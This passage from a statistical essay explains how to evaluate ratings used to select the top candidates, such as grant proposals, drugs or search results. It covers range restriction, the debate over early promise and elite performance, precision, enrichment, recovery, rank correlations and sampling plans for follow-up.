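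If the researcher selects proposals on later value alone, the correlation between rating and later value in this example is still positive, at 0.21 among the 50 most valuable proposals, the same as among the 50 top-rated. But a line fitted to the 50 most valuable is far too flat. One more standard deviation of rating appears to add about 0.09 standard deviations of later value, when the true figure is 0.5. The sample also leaves out failures, and so would probably not include the ten average proposals that panels badly overrated in the earlier example.

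In this case, the spurious negative correlation is between the rating and the other causes of success. Across the pool, the rating is unrelated to the part of later value that it doesn't predict. Among the 50 most valuable proposals, the correlation between the two is about −0.71, because a proposal with a modest rating had to be very strong in other ways to get there. A researcher who saw only the successes might conclude that panels mark proposals down for the qualities that make research valuable.

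Even a funder's own list of grants can include proposals selected in different ways. The National Cancer Institute, for example, makes some awards outside its paylines. If staff chose these exceptions for other strengths, as with the students in the GRE dispute, including them can make the rating look weaker than it is. The funder should record how each proposal was selected and run the main test on those selected by rating.

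### The dispute over early promise

Researchers who study expertise have argued about selected samples for years. According to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, some found no strong link between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no role in becoming an expert. Critics replied that a sample of experts leaves out most of the variation in ability. Those researchers had found no strong link, but a December 2025 review in the journal *Science* reported a reversed one.

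*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 datasets covering 34,839 international top performers in sport, science, chess and music. The researchers found that top performers in youth and in adulthood are mostly different people. In international sport, nearly 90% are different. Among the most successful adults, those who reached the very top had tended to do worse early on than those just below them. For example, the early work of Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry was cited less than that of nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 their ratings had been 62 points lower.

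Güllich and colleagues concluded that the path to world-class performance differs from the path to early success. World-class adults had practised their own discipline less and others more, and had improved more gradually. They considered whether the pattern could be explained by a narrowed range or by regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. They rejected both, arguing that neither explains a negative relation or predictors that point in opposite directions for juniors and adults.

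The 90% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because it is the share of people in the top group at either age who were in it at only one age. In the grant table, where the correlation is 0.5, 88 proposals are in the top 50 on at least one measure and 12 are in it on both, so 86% are "different" by the same calculation.

The negative relation between early and adult performance drew the sharper criticism. In a reply quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard argues that the two are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relation. A comment on The Common Reader explains that someone with a weak start could enter an elite sample only through outstanding adult results, while a youthful star could enter it with moderate ones. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the same suspicion, noting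 that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. A later preprint, *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, supports the criticism with simulations and long-run data from chess and athletics. It reports that selection alone can weaken a predictor or reverse its direction, and that the result depends heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

The criticism holds only if early performance helped people enter the samples or stay in them. Most of the comparisons in the review sort people by adult success, such as medallists against national-level athletes or laureates against nominees. In the grant example, selecting on later value alone weakened the correlation to 0.21 but left it positive. Güllich and colleagues are therefore right that a narrowed range would not by itself produce a negative relation. Selection on both early and adult performance would produce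 one, and their two objections don't address that kind of selection. It is plausible in sport, where academies and squads pick people young and a former junior champion may keep a place with ordinary adult results. It is less plausible in the world chess rankings, which depend on results alone, but that comparison rests on 15 players against 9.

A youth academy doesn't need to settle this question, because it chooses among children whose adult performance nobody knows yet. It needs results grouped by early performance, which the review also reports. About 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors went on to do so as adults. Their odds of doing so were about 49 times those of other athletes in the sport, though some of that advantage may come from the coaching that promising juniors receive. The negative relation among adult champions, whether real or not, gives the academy no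 reason to prefer slower children. The academy should worry more that 72% of senior internationals had not competed internationally as juniors, because admitting only junior internationals would exclude most future senior internationals.

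## Statistics that measure performance at the top

Once a funder has fixed its pool, its number of grants and its measure of later value, it has to summarize the results in a figure it can act on. Some statistics count the good winners, others add up the value the winners produced, and others test whether the ratings ranked the winners correctly. In the grant example, the same rating scores 4% on one reasonable statistic and 88% on another.

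### Counting good choices

Top-k precision is the share of the k highest-rated candidates that are good by a stated standard. The standard used earlier counts a proposal as good if it is among the 50 most valuable. By that standard, about 12 of the 50 funded proposals are good, a precision of 24.4%. A lottery would select 2.5 good proposals on average. Enrichment is precision divided by the share of good candidates in the whole pool. Here it is 24.4% divided by 5%, or about 4.9, so selecting by rating yields almost five times as many good proposals as a lottery would.

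Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, argued for counting successes in this way. An employer needs a better set of employees, not an accurate prediction for each applicant. Psychologists at the time, however, often judged an employment test by how much it reduced the error in predicting one person's performance. A test that correlates 0.5 with performance reduces this error by only 13%, because the standard deviation of performance among people with the same score is still 87% of that among all applicants. But if half the applicants would do satisfactory work and the employer uses this test to hire the 30% with the highest scores, 74% of the new employees will be satisfactory. An employer that hires only the top 20% with this test gets a slightly higher percentage of satisfactory employees than one that has a perfect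 test but must hire 65% of applicants.

The precision figures below come from Taylor and Russell's tables for normally distributed quantities and apply to a funder that picks the top-rated 5%. Only the definition of "good" changes from row to row.

| "Good" means | Precision of a lottery | Precision at r = 0.2 | Precision at r = 0.5 | Enrichment at r = 0.5 | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
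| Top 5% | 5% | 11% | 24% | 4.9 | 20 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 19% | 39% | 3.9 | 10 |
| Top 20% | 20% | 33% | 59% | 2.9 | 5 |
| Top half | 50% | 67% | 88% | 1.8 | 2 |

A funder that counts every above-average proposal as a success can report that 88% of its grants succeeded. By the same standard, 50% would have succeeded if the grants had been chosen by lottery, and 67% if they had been chosen with a much weaker rating. The funder should therefore define success before it sees the outcomes, and report the lottery's precision next to its own.

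Enrichment includes that comparison, but it can't exceed 1 divided by the share of good candidates, because precision can't exceed 100%. The 1.8 in the bottom row is close to its maximum, while the 4.9 in the top row is far below its maximum. Enrichment is therefore hard to compare across pools with different shares of good candidates.

In *An Improved Metric and Benchmark*, Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024) examine the problem that the ceiling on enrichment causes in standard tests of docking programs, which are used in drug discovery. DUD-E, a widely used test set, has on average 61 decoys (molecules presumed not to work) for each active molecule, so enrichment can't rise much above 60. They estimate that a computer search needs an enrichment of about 1,000 to match laboratories that test hundreds of thousands of random molecules.

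Their solution is to calculate enrichment the other way round, which Bayes' theorem allows:

enrichment = share of good candidates rated above the cut-off / share of all candidates rated above the cut-off

In the grant example this is again 24.4% divided by 5%. The denominator can be calculated from ratings alone, so a funder could compare the ratings of a sample of proposals known to be good with those of the whole pool, without following up every proposal. A sample containing only successes is misleading on its own, but here the pool provides the comparison. The successes have to be a fair sample of all good proposals, including some that the funder turned down. If they all come from the funder's own grants, they are all above the cut-off and the calculation is worthless.

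Enrichment also depends on how hard the test is, so it reflects both the rating and the pool. With this formula and a cut-off of 1%, the docking program AutoDock Vina had a median enrichment of 7.7 on DUD-E, but only 1.5 and 1.3 on the two parts of a new test set by Brocidiacono and colleagues. They suggest that DUD-E's active molecules bind unusually tightly, and that its decoys differ from the active molecules in ways a model can exploit. The new set also covers different proteins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either cause.

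Ties can make precision arbitrary. In the earlier case where 120 proposals share the top mark, about 22 of them are among the 50 most valuable. Depending on how the funder breaks the tie, its 50 grants could include all 22 or none, so precision could range from 0% to 44%. A fair figure is the average over every way of breaking the tie. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, derive a shortcut for such averages, in which each tied candidate counts in proportion to the places available. Each of the 120 proposals then counts as 50/120 of a grant, which gives about 9 of the most valuable proposals and a precision of 18%.

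Ties are common in real rankings. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 72% of the rankings from six years of entries to a search-engine contest, with about 12 documents in a typical tied group. Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as document number, makes two rankings seem to agree more than they do, because the rule puts tied documents in the same order in both.

Precision also leaves out the good candidates that the funder missed. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all good candidates who are selected. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the guide to a modern program for these calculations, includes a case in which half the applicants are good and the employer hires a fifth of all applicants. About 70% of those hired are good, but recall is only 28%. In the first row of the table, precision and recall are both 24% because the number of grants equals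 the number of good proposals.

The same program can also calculate the correlation needed to reach a target precision. According to Taylor and Russell's tables, a funder needs a correlation of 0.8 for half of its 50 grants to go to the 50 most valuable proposals.

### The enrichment curve

A tester can calculate recall at every cut-off and plot it, instead of choosing one k. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (Ash and Hughes-Oliver, 2021) describes the standard plot. The horizontal axis is the share of candidates chosen, in order of rating, and the vertical axis is the share of all good candidates found. A lottery gives a diagonal line. A perfect rating's line reaches 100% when the number chosen equals the number of good candidates, and a real rating's line usually falls between the two. In the paper's example, with 85 active molecules among about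 3,200, the perfect line reaches 100% after 85 tests.

The curve can show faults that are not visible at a single cut-off. The table below gives a few points on the curve for the grant example, where the 50 most valuable proposals count as good. The third column covers the earlier case in which panels badly overrate ten average proposals.

| Proposals chosen | Good ones found, sound rating | Good ones found, ten overrated | Good ones found, lottery | Enrichment, sound rating |
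|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 10 | 2.9 |

The two ratings look almost identical if only the top 200 are compared. In the top 50, they differ by less than two proposals, which could easily be due to chance. In the top 10, the faulty rating is barely better than a lottery because overrated proposals take nearly all the places. The funder would want to know this even if it has 50 grants to give, since a budget cut could leave it choosing from the top 10.

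The ranking of competing ratings can also change with the cut-off. Clyde, Duan and Stevens (2020), in *Regression Enrichment Surfaces*, compared four models for predicting how well drugs work against cancer cells. Model C had the smallest average error and tied for the highest r² (the squared correlation). Yet it was the only model that failed to place all the top drugs in the best-scoring 10% of its predictions. But it was the best choice for a laboratory that could test only 0.1% of the drugs. A tester could therefore argue for or against model C by choosing the cut-off after seeing the results.

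Clyde and colleagues also vary the definition of "good". They plot the overlap between the chosen group and the good group, as a share of the largest overlap possible, for every pair of cut-offs, which gives a surface instead of a curve. This is useful when there is no natural standard for what counts as good, as is often the case in research.

A funder with 50 grants to award should read the curve at 50 first, then use the rest of it to see whether the result depends on that number. The start of the curve is based on the fewest outcomes, so its confidence intervals are wide, and a measure over the whole range is sometimes more stable.

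### How much value the choices capture

Precision and the enrichment curve count all good candidates equally, which matters little unless a few of them hold most of the value. Suppose later value in the grant example follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows the normal curve), with the best 5% of proposals producing 44% of the total. The 12 best proposals then produce about 22% of the total, while the 12 ranked 39th to 50th by value produce about 5%. Precision would be the same for a rating that identified only the first 12 as for one that identified only the last 12.

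Selection gain avoids this because it averages the later values themselves. Its weakness is that 1.03 standard deviations means little to someone who doesn't know how much was possible. Recovery, the figure used earlier for AI judges, answers that:

recovery = (mean value of those chosen − mean value of a random choice) / (mean value of the best possible choice − mean value of a random choice)

If the funder could see later values in advance and picked the 50 highest, those 50 would average 2.06 standard deviations above the pool's mean. Recovery is therefore 1.03 / 2.06, or 50%. A recovery of 0% means the selection did no better than a lottery, and a negative recovery means it did worse.

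Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, showed that this ratio equals the correlation, r, at every cut-off when two conditions hold. First, the relation between rating and later value must be a straight line, so that the chosen candidates' mean later value is r times their mean rating, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Second, ratings and later values must have distributions of the same shape, though not necessarily normal. The top 5% by later value are then as far above average in later value as the top 5% by rating are in rating, so dividing the chosen candidates' mean later value by that of the top 5% by later value gives r.

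When either condition fails, recovery has to be calculated directly from the outcomes. In Brogden's example, 51 people average 4.0 on a seven-point performance scale. The 12 chosen average about 4.9 and the 12 best performers about 6.0, so recovery is roughly 45%. The calculation uses no correlation or assumption about the ratings, which can be as crude as pass or fail.

In the uneven case, the proposals are in the same order as before, so precision is still 24%. The 50 funded proposals now produce about 18.5% of all the value, compared with 5% for a lottery and 44% for a perfect choice, so recovery is about 35%. The correlation between ratings and value has fallen to about 0.26 because a few very large successes dominate it, so a funder that used it as a measure of recovery would underrate its panels.

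Regret is the value lost by not making the best possible choice. For the 50 grants, it is 2.06 − 1.03, or 1.03 standard deviations per grant. For a single decision, regret contains the same information as recovery, but it is in the original units, so readers can see whether the loss is large enough to matter. In Landesberg's example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that gives them all the same score has a recovery of 0% and a regret of about 0.16. If the answers were worth 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79, recovery would still be 0%, but regret would be only 0.005.

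For the same reason, a tester with many separate contests shouldn't calculate recovery for each one and average the results. Contests in which the candidates hardly differ would count as much as those in which the choice matters. Landesberg averages the gains across all prompts and then divides.

Counting correct picks and measuring their value give the most different results when the funder chooses a single winner. Top-1 accuracy, the chance that the top-rated proposal is the best, is only about 4% in the pool of 1,000. But the top-rated proposal's expected later value is 1.62 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.24 for the best proposal, so the funder again recovers 50% of the possible gain. Top-1 accuracy is the right measure only if the second-best proposal is worth nothing, as when only one key in a set opens a lock.

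### Whether the top is in the right order

None of these statistics depends on the order of the 50 winners, so a funder that varies the size of its grants or may face a budget cut also needs statistics that do. The simplest are the two already calculated for the 50 winners, a tail correlation of 0.21 and a pairwise accuracy of about 56%. Many researchers instead report Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. As *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* points out, tau without ties is pairwise accuracy on another scale, equal to twice the accuracy minus 1. Tau is 0.33 across the whole pool and about 0.12 among the 50 winners.

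When a rating gives two candidates the same score, the tester has to decide how to count that pair. In Landesberg's main test, the judge was right on 67.6% of the pairs to which it gave different scores. Accuracy fell to 55.2% when each tied pair was counted as half right, because a coin toss would settle it. The second figure is closer to the accuracy a user would get.

Unlike a tail correlation, which discards everyone outside the tail, top-weighted rank measures use the whole list but give more weight to mistakes near the top. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed one such measure, average-precision (AP) correlation, in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (2008). For each candidate except the first, AP correlation takes the share of higher-ranked candidates who belong above that candidate. It then averages these shares, doubles the result and subtracts 1, so that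 it runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. A mistake near the top counts for more because the shares there are calculated from fewer candidates.

Eight items have the true order 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8. One rating misorders the top four, giving 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, and another misorders the bottom four, giving 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6. Each puts 5 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 0.64 for both. AP correlation uses the share of items above each place that are correctly ranked above the item there. In the first list, the shares from the second place down are 0, 0, 1/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. They average 0.62, and doubling that and subtracting 1 gives an AP correlation of 0.24. In the second list, the shares are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 2/3 and 5/7, which give 0.77.

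*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) adapts Kendall's tau by giving each pair of candidates a weight, for example 1 divided by the first candidate's rank plus 1 divided by the second's. The index is the average of two calculations, each using the ranks from one of the two lists. Unlike the original AP correlation, it allows ties.

Rank-biased overlap works differently. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d places that the two lists have in common, and then averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

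rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where A₁ is the overlap at depth 1, A₂ at depth 2, and so on. It runs from 0 to 1, and it works even if the two lists contain different candidates or someone has recorded only the top of each. A funder could use it to compare the shortlists of two panels. The average depth at which it looks is 1 / (1 − p), which is 10 places at p = 0.9. A funder with 50 grants would want p nearer 0.98.

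The five scores for the two lists of eight are:

| Measure | Mistakes in the first four places | Mistakes in the last four places |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Weighted tau, with Vigna's weights | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| AP correlation | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

The second list scores better on all the weighted measures, but how badly the first one scores depends on the measure. Someone who wanted to defend the first list could choose rank-biased overlap with p at 0.9 and report 0.78. The weights therefore need to be set in advance, like the definition of "good".

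These differences matter with real data too. Yilmaz and colleagues examined a shortcut for ranking the search engines in a public contest, which was to judge only the documents that some engine had placed first. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.73 with the full ranking, but tau was −0.38 among the ten best engines and 0.96 among the ten worst. Ten engines is a small group, and some weakening is normal in a narrow range, but the group of the ten worst was just as small. AP correlation for the whole list was 0.61. Yilmaz and colleagues also prove that AP correlation equals tau on average when mistakes are spread evenly, so an AP correlation well below tau usually points to mistakes near the top.

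In another contest, a method had a tau of 0.95, above the 0.9 threshold at which researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent, but the engine it ranked first was actually the eleventh best. AP correlation was lower, at 0.86, but that value would not seem alarming without looking at the list. A funder that cares about the first few places therefore needs to check them directly rather than rely on a summary statistic.

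Tau can also understate agreement at the top. Vigna compared several measures of how important each page of English Wikipedia is. The number of incoming links and PageRank, which also accounts for the importance of the linking pages, produced nearly the same top 20, but their tau was only 0.75 because millions of obscure pages were in more or less random order. Another measure, closeness, put remote villages and lists of members of parliament at the top, yet its tau with a sensible alternative was 0.92. Vigna's weighted tau was 0.95 for the first pair and 0.28 for the second.

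The weighted tau depended on how quickly the weights fell with rank. With a slower fall, it was almost the same as the ordinary tau, and with a faster one, it was 1.00 for every pair of sensible measures that Vigna tried, including pairs whose top 20s clearly differed.

Rank measures ignore how far apart proposals are in value, so swapping two nearly equal proposals lowers the score as much as swapping a great success and a failure in the same two positions. A funder that has measured later value on a meaningful scale loses information by converting it to ranks, and would do better to calculate the value gained by funding proposals in the rated order.

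### Matching the statistic to the decision

A funder that gives larger grants to higher-rated proposals can measure the value of the ranking by the proposals' average later value, weighted by grant size. With equal grants, this average is 1.03. If grants are proportional to ratings, measured in standard deviations above the mean, it rises only to 1.06. If they are proportional to the distance above the cut-off, so that the lowest-rated winners get almost nothing, it reaches 1.20. These figures assume that a pound achieves as much in a large grant as in a small one. If the ratings didn't predict anything within the top 50, all three would be 1.03.

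A funder that uses the rating only to remove weak proposals before a fuller review is instead mainly worried about discarding good ones. The relevant figures are sensitivity, the share of good candidates that survive, and specificity, the share of the others that the filter removes, as Waller defines them in the documentation for another program of this kind. If the funder drops the lower-rated half of its 1,000 proposals, about 44 of the 50 most valuable survive, a sensitivity of 88%. The filter removes 494 of the other 950, a specificity of 52%. Precision among the survivors is only 9%, but this is acceptable because the funder will choose among them in the fuller review.

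| Decision | Main statistic | Result in the grant example | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one | Regret and recovery for the top-rated candidate | 1.62 standard deviations lost; 50% recovered | Top-1 accuracy (4%), if second best is worth little |
| Fund k equally | Selection gain and recovery at k | 1.03 standard deviations; 50% recovered | Precision (24%) with the lottery's figure (5%), and the enrichment curve |
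| Fund in proportion to rating | Average later value weighted by money | 1.06, compared with 1.03 for equal grants | Tail correlation (0.21) and pairwise accuracy in the tail (56%) |
| Filter out the bad | Sensitivity at the filter's cut-off | 88% when half are removed | Specificity (52%) |

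## How many outcomes are needed, and which to collect

The results in the grant example assume the funder knows the later value of all 1,000 proposals. In practice, it learns the value of only some, and slowly. Fifty grants are enough to show that the ratings beat a lottery, but testing whether they rank the best proposals correctly takes several times as many.

### How many outcomes each question takes

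A tester usually plans for two risks. A 5% significance level means a 5% chance of reporting a relation where none exists. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the relation if it is as strong as expected, and so a 20% chance of missing it.

For a correlation, the statistician Ronald Fisher supplied the standard calculation. Estimates of r are lopsided, because r can't exceed 1, so Fisher converted r to another scale:

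z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, estimates from N outcomes follow a nearly normal curve around the true value. Their standard error, meaning the standard deviation they would have if the study were repeated many times, is 1 / √(N − 3). An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to get that far, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors out. This gives the number of outcomes:

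N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

An overall correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.549 and needs 29 outcomes. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G\*Power software*, a tutorial for a planning program, gives the same number. Stronger correlations need very few outcomes. *Quantitative expression of estrogen, progesterone and human epidermal growth factor receptor-2*, a Ugandan study of breast tumours, calculated that eight patients would be enough, based on an expected correlation of 0.85 between two laboratory methods.

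Detecting the tail correlation of 0.21 (z = 0.213) requires 176 outcomes, all from the top 5% of proposals. If the funder followed up proposals at random, one in 20 would be in the top 5%, so it would have to follow up about 3,500. At 50 grants a year, collecting 176 outcomes would take four funding rounds. A funder that would act only on a positive relation can use a one-sided test, which requires 139 outcomes.

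With a single round of 50 grants, the 95% interval around a tail correlation of 0.21 runs from −0.07 to 0.46. The chance of a significant result is only about 31%, so a sound rating would usually fail this test.

These figures are approximate for a group above a cut-off. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* explains that Fisher's method assumes ratings and outcomes are both normally distributed, but ratings above a cut-off cluster just above it and become rarer higher up. The error is small enough for planning when the correlation is low and outcomes scatter evenly around a straight line. Once the funder has its results, it can check the interval by bootstrapping: drawing many samples of 50 from its own 50 grants, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the correlation varies between samples.

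Precision is easier to pin down. If 12 of the 50 grants are good, precision is 24% and the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, gives a formula for such intervals that a funder can work out by hand. With p as the observed share,

lower limit = p / (p + λ(1 − p)), upper limit = p / (p + (1 − p)/λ), where λ = exp(1.96 / √(p(1 − p)N))

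For 12 out of 50, λ is 1.91 and the interval is 14% to 38%. Both versions exclude the lottery's 5%, but neither could distinguish a sound rating, which finds 12.2 good proposals, from the one with ten overrated proposals, which finds 10.5.

Selection gain needs only about 30 outcomes, because the funded proposals are a full standard deviation better than the pool on average.

| Question | Outcomes needed for 80% power | Where they come from |
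|---|---|---|
| Is an overall correlation of 0.5 above zero? | 29 | Whole pool, at random |
| Is a selection gain of 1.03 above zero? | About 15 + 15 | Funded proposals, and the whole pool at random |
| Is a tail correlation of 0.21 above zero? | 176 | Top 5% only |
| The same, without targeting the top | About 3,500 | Whole pool, at random |

### Which candidates to follow up

The funder knows every proposal's rating before it collects any outcomes, so it can use stratified sampling to choose which proposals to follow up. It divides the pool into groups by rating, follows up a larger share of the proposals in the groups near the top, and corrects for the uneven shares afterwards.

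Suppose the funder can collect 200 outcomes. It follows up all 50 proposals above the cut-off, since they are the ones it is choosing. It also follows up 50 of the next 100, to see how the proposals it would fund with a slightly larger budget turn out, and 100 of the remaining 850. The funder has to draw the proposals from these two lower groups by lot, because staff who pick the interesting ones would bring back the selection problems described earlier.

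Each outcome then gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being drawn. If the funder followed up one in seven proposals in a group, each proposal it followed up counts as seven. In the table, "good" means reaching a fixed standard that 5% of the pool meets, and the counts are a typical result.

| Rank by rating | Proposals | Followed up | Weight | Good in sample | Estimated good in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
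| 1–50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 51–150 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 151–500 | 350 | 50 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | | 22 | 55 |

The weighted sample gives an estimate of 55 good proposals in the pool, close to the true 50. The ratings picked 12 of these, for an estimated recall of 22%. Without weights, the funder would divide 12 by the 22 good proposals in the sample and report a recall of 55%. It would also underestimate the selection gain as 0.65 standard deviations instead of 1.03. So many of the 200 sampled proposals come from the top that their unweighted average is 0.38 standard deviations above the pool's, which shrinks the winners' lead by that amount.

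With the weights, the standard error of the gain is about 0.14. It would be 0.27 for 200 proposals drawn at random, of which only about ten would be in the top 5%. A random sample would need more than 700 outcomes to bring the standard error down to 0.14.

The stratified design is slightly worse than a random sample for estimating how many good proposals the ratings missed. The example has 38 of them, and the standard error of the estimate is about 13, compared with 12 from a random sample. Half of the missed proposals are in the large group ranked 151 to 500, where each sampled success counts as seven. Any estimate of recall depends on these thinly sampled groups, and a funder that followed up only its own grants could not estimate recall.

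A budget can also be split by Neyman allocation, which gives each group a share in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected rate in that group of whatever the tester is counting. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on speech-recognition models, gives an example in which two models disagree on 10% of recordings, with an assumed error rate of 20% in that group and 5% in the rest. The formula assigns about 17% of the labels to the disagreements, which cuts the variance of the estimate by only about 8% compared with random sampling. In the grant example, using Neyman allocation for the 150 outcomes below the cut-off would reduce the standard error for missed proposals from about 13 to 12.

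The formula needs rates that the tester usually doesn't know yet. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) therefore samples each group in proportion to its size and, within each group, favours cases that a rough score marks as likely errors. The paper compares this method with random sampling for estimating a classifier's error rate on six datasets. The largest improvement was on handwritten digits, where 100 labels gave about as good an estimate as 900 randomly sampled ones. On breast cancer data, favouring high scores without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted errors poorly, but adding groups made it 1.65 times as efficient. On another set of digits, using the scores alone worked better than combining them with groups.

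Poor ratings make sampling less efficient but don't bias the result. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point about platforms that check how much harmful material their filters miss. The classifier only sorts comments into groups, and people then judge the sampled comments, so a bad classifier makes the groups less useful without changing the judgements. This holds only if every candidate had some chance of being drawn, because weighting can't correct for a group that the tester left out.

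Stratified sampling helps most when good cases are rare. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a check on a language model that finds passages about wages in notes of conversations with firms. Stratified sampling cut the standard deviation of estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014. Without stratification, the same reduction would take nearly six times as many labels. Stratified sampling reduced the standard deviation of estimated precision less, from 0.045 to 0.036.

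A grant funder can't observe the results of research that nobody carried out, whereas a laboratory can test any molecule in its library and a developer can have any answer checked. Following up rejected proposals that found money elsewhere costs the funder little, but another funder chose them, so they don't represent the other rejected proposals. The sound alternative is to pick a few proposals below the funding line by lottery and fund them. Fifty such awards spread over several rounds would give a usable estimate of the gain, though not of recall.

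### Borrowing from the rest of the pool

Nicholls, who writes about drug screening, thinks testers worry too much about the top of the ranking, and defends a measure that covers the whole range, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of good candidates above a cut-off against the share of bad candidates above it, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good candidate has a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. It is 0.5 for a random rating and 1 for a perfect one.

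Nicholls rejects as misinformed the critics' objection that most of this area has nothing to do with the few candidates anyone will choose. Because the AUC uses all the data, it has a smaller relative error, and averaged over many tests it estimates early performance better than measures designed for that purpose. In the grant example, with all 1,000 outcomes known, the AUC is about 0.79, nearly eight standard errors above the lottery's 0.5, while precision in the top 50 is only three to four standard errors above the lottery's 5%. Comparing only part of the area under each curve would be a compromise, but *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that such comparisons can lack power and depend heavily on the range chosen.

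The same reasoning applies to selection gain. From 200 random outcomes, the funder could estimate the overall correlation and multiply it by the winners' average rating of 2.06. The resulting estimate, 1.03, has a standard error of about 0.11, which is smaller than the 0.14 from the design aimed at the top, and it requires no extra outcomes from the tail.

This estimate is reliable only if the relation continues unchanged into the tail. In the earlier case where the 50 winners were no better than the pool, the overall correlation was still 0.40, and multiplying it by 2.06 gives an estimated gain of 0.82 when the true gain is zero. The AUC can also miss a failure in the tail. When panels overrate ten average proposals, it falls by only about 0.01, although the number of good proposals in the top ten drops from 3.6 to 0.7.

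Nicholls accepts that a single AUC can mislead, for instance when a rating separates good from bad in the middle of the range but not at the top. Nicholls argues that such quirks cancel out over many tests, and that average curves in drug screening have a regular shape. A funder with one pool has nothing to average over, and its curve may have a different shape. For an AUC of 0.79, the formula Nicholls uses for a typical curve gives about 20 good proposals among the 50 winners. The example has 12, even though nothing is wrong with the rating.

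In drug screening, AUC and enrichment in the top 1% can diverge widely. When Brocidiacono and colleagues tested models on one part of their new benchmark, a neural network had a median AUC of 0.72 and a simple method based on similar known molecules had 0.70. The network's enrichment in the top 1% was 0.2, worse than picking at random, while the simple method's was 6.2. The interval around 6.2 ran from 0.12 to 7.3, so the contrast is uncertain, but no one could have predicted it from the AUCs.

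Borrowing is reasonable when earlier pools of the same kind, with outcomes collected up to the highest ratings, have shown that the relation stays straight or keeps the same curve. It is unsafe when the rating has a ceiling, when applicants have reason to inflate their scores, or when the funder plans to select more strictly than before. Pfaffel and colleagues' missing-data method borrows in the other direction, using the relation among accepted applicants to fill in the unknown outcomes of rejected ones, so it needs similar care.

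A funder can use both estimates if it collects some outcomes from the top and checks that they agree with the value predicted from the rest. Outcomes from fifty grants would easily show if the winners were no better than average. That many would probably not reveal the ten overrated proposals, which lower the average by 0.17. Detecting a shortfall of that size with 80% power takes more than 200 grants.

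### Uncertainty along the enrichment curve

A statistic is less informative when it is based on fewer candidates. Zhou, Kumar and colleagues (2026) present a drug-screening benchmark in *TopU-LBVS* whose smallest libraries hold about 400 molecules. When they reserved a fifth of such a library for testing, the top 1% of the test set was less than one molecule. They found enrichment at 1% and 5% too unstable in these small libraries, so they reported it at 10%. That figure is more stable, but most laboratories select a smaller share of molecules.

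Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, work out how uncertain each point on an enrichment curve is. The usual interval for a proportion needs a slight correction because the cut-off comes from the sample. If one more candidate scores highly, another drops out of the chosen group. The correction depends on how likely a candidate right at the cut-off is to be good. In the grant example that chance is about 17%, and the corrected standard error is about 10% smaller than the usual one.

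A second correction applies when a tester compares two ratings on the same candidates. Their errors partly cancel, because an unusual set of candidates affects both. Ash and Hughes-Oliver again used the set of about 3,200 molecules, 85 of them active, to compare the best docking program with a combined score. The combined score's top 10% contained 5.9 percentage points more of the active molecules. The standard error of that difference was 6.1 points assuming the two scores were independent and 2.5 points after accounting for their overlap. Ignoring the overlap increases the standard error as much as discarding more than four-fifths of the data would.

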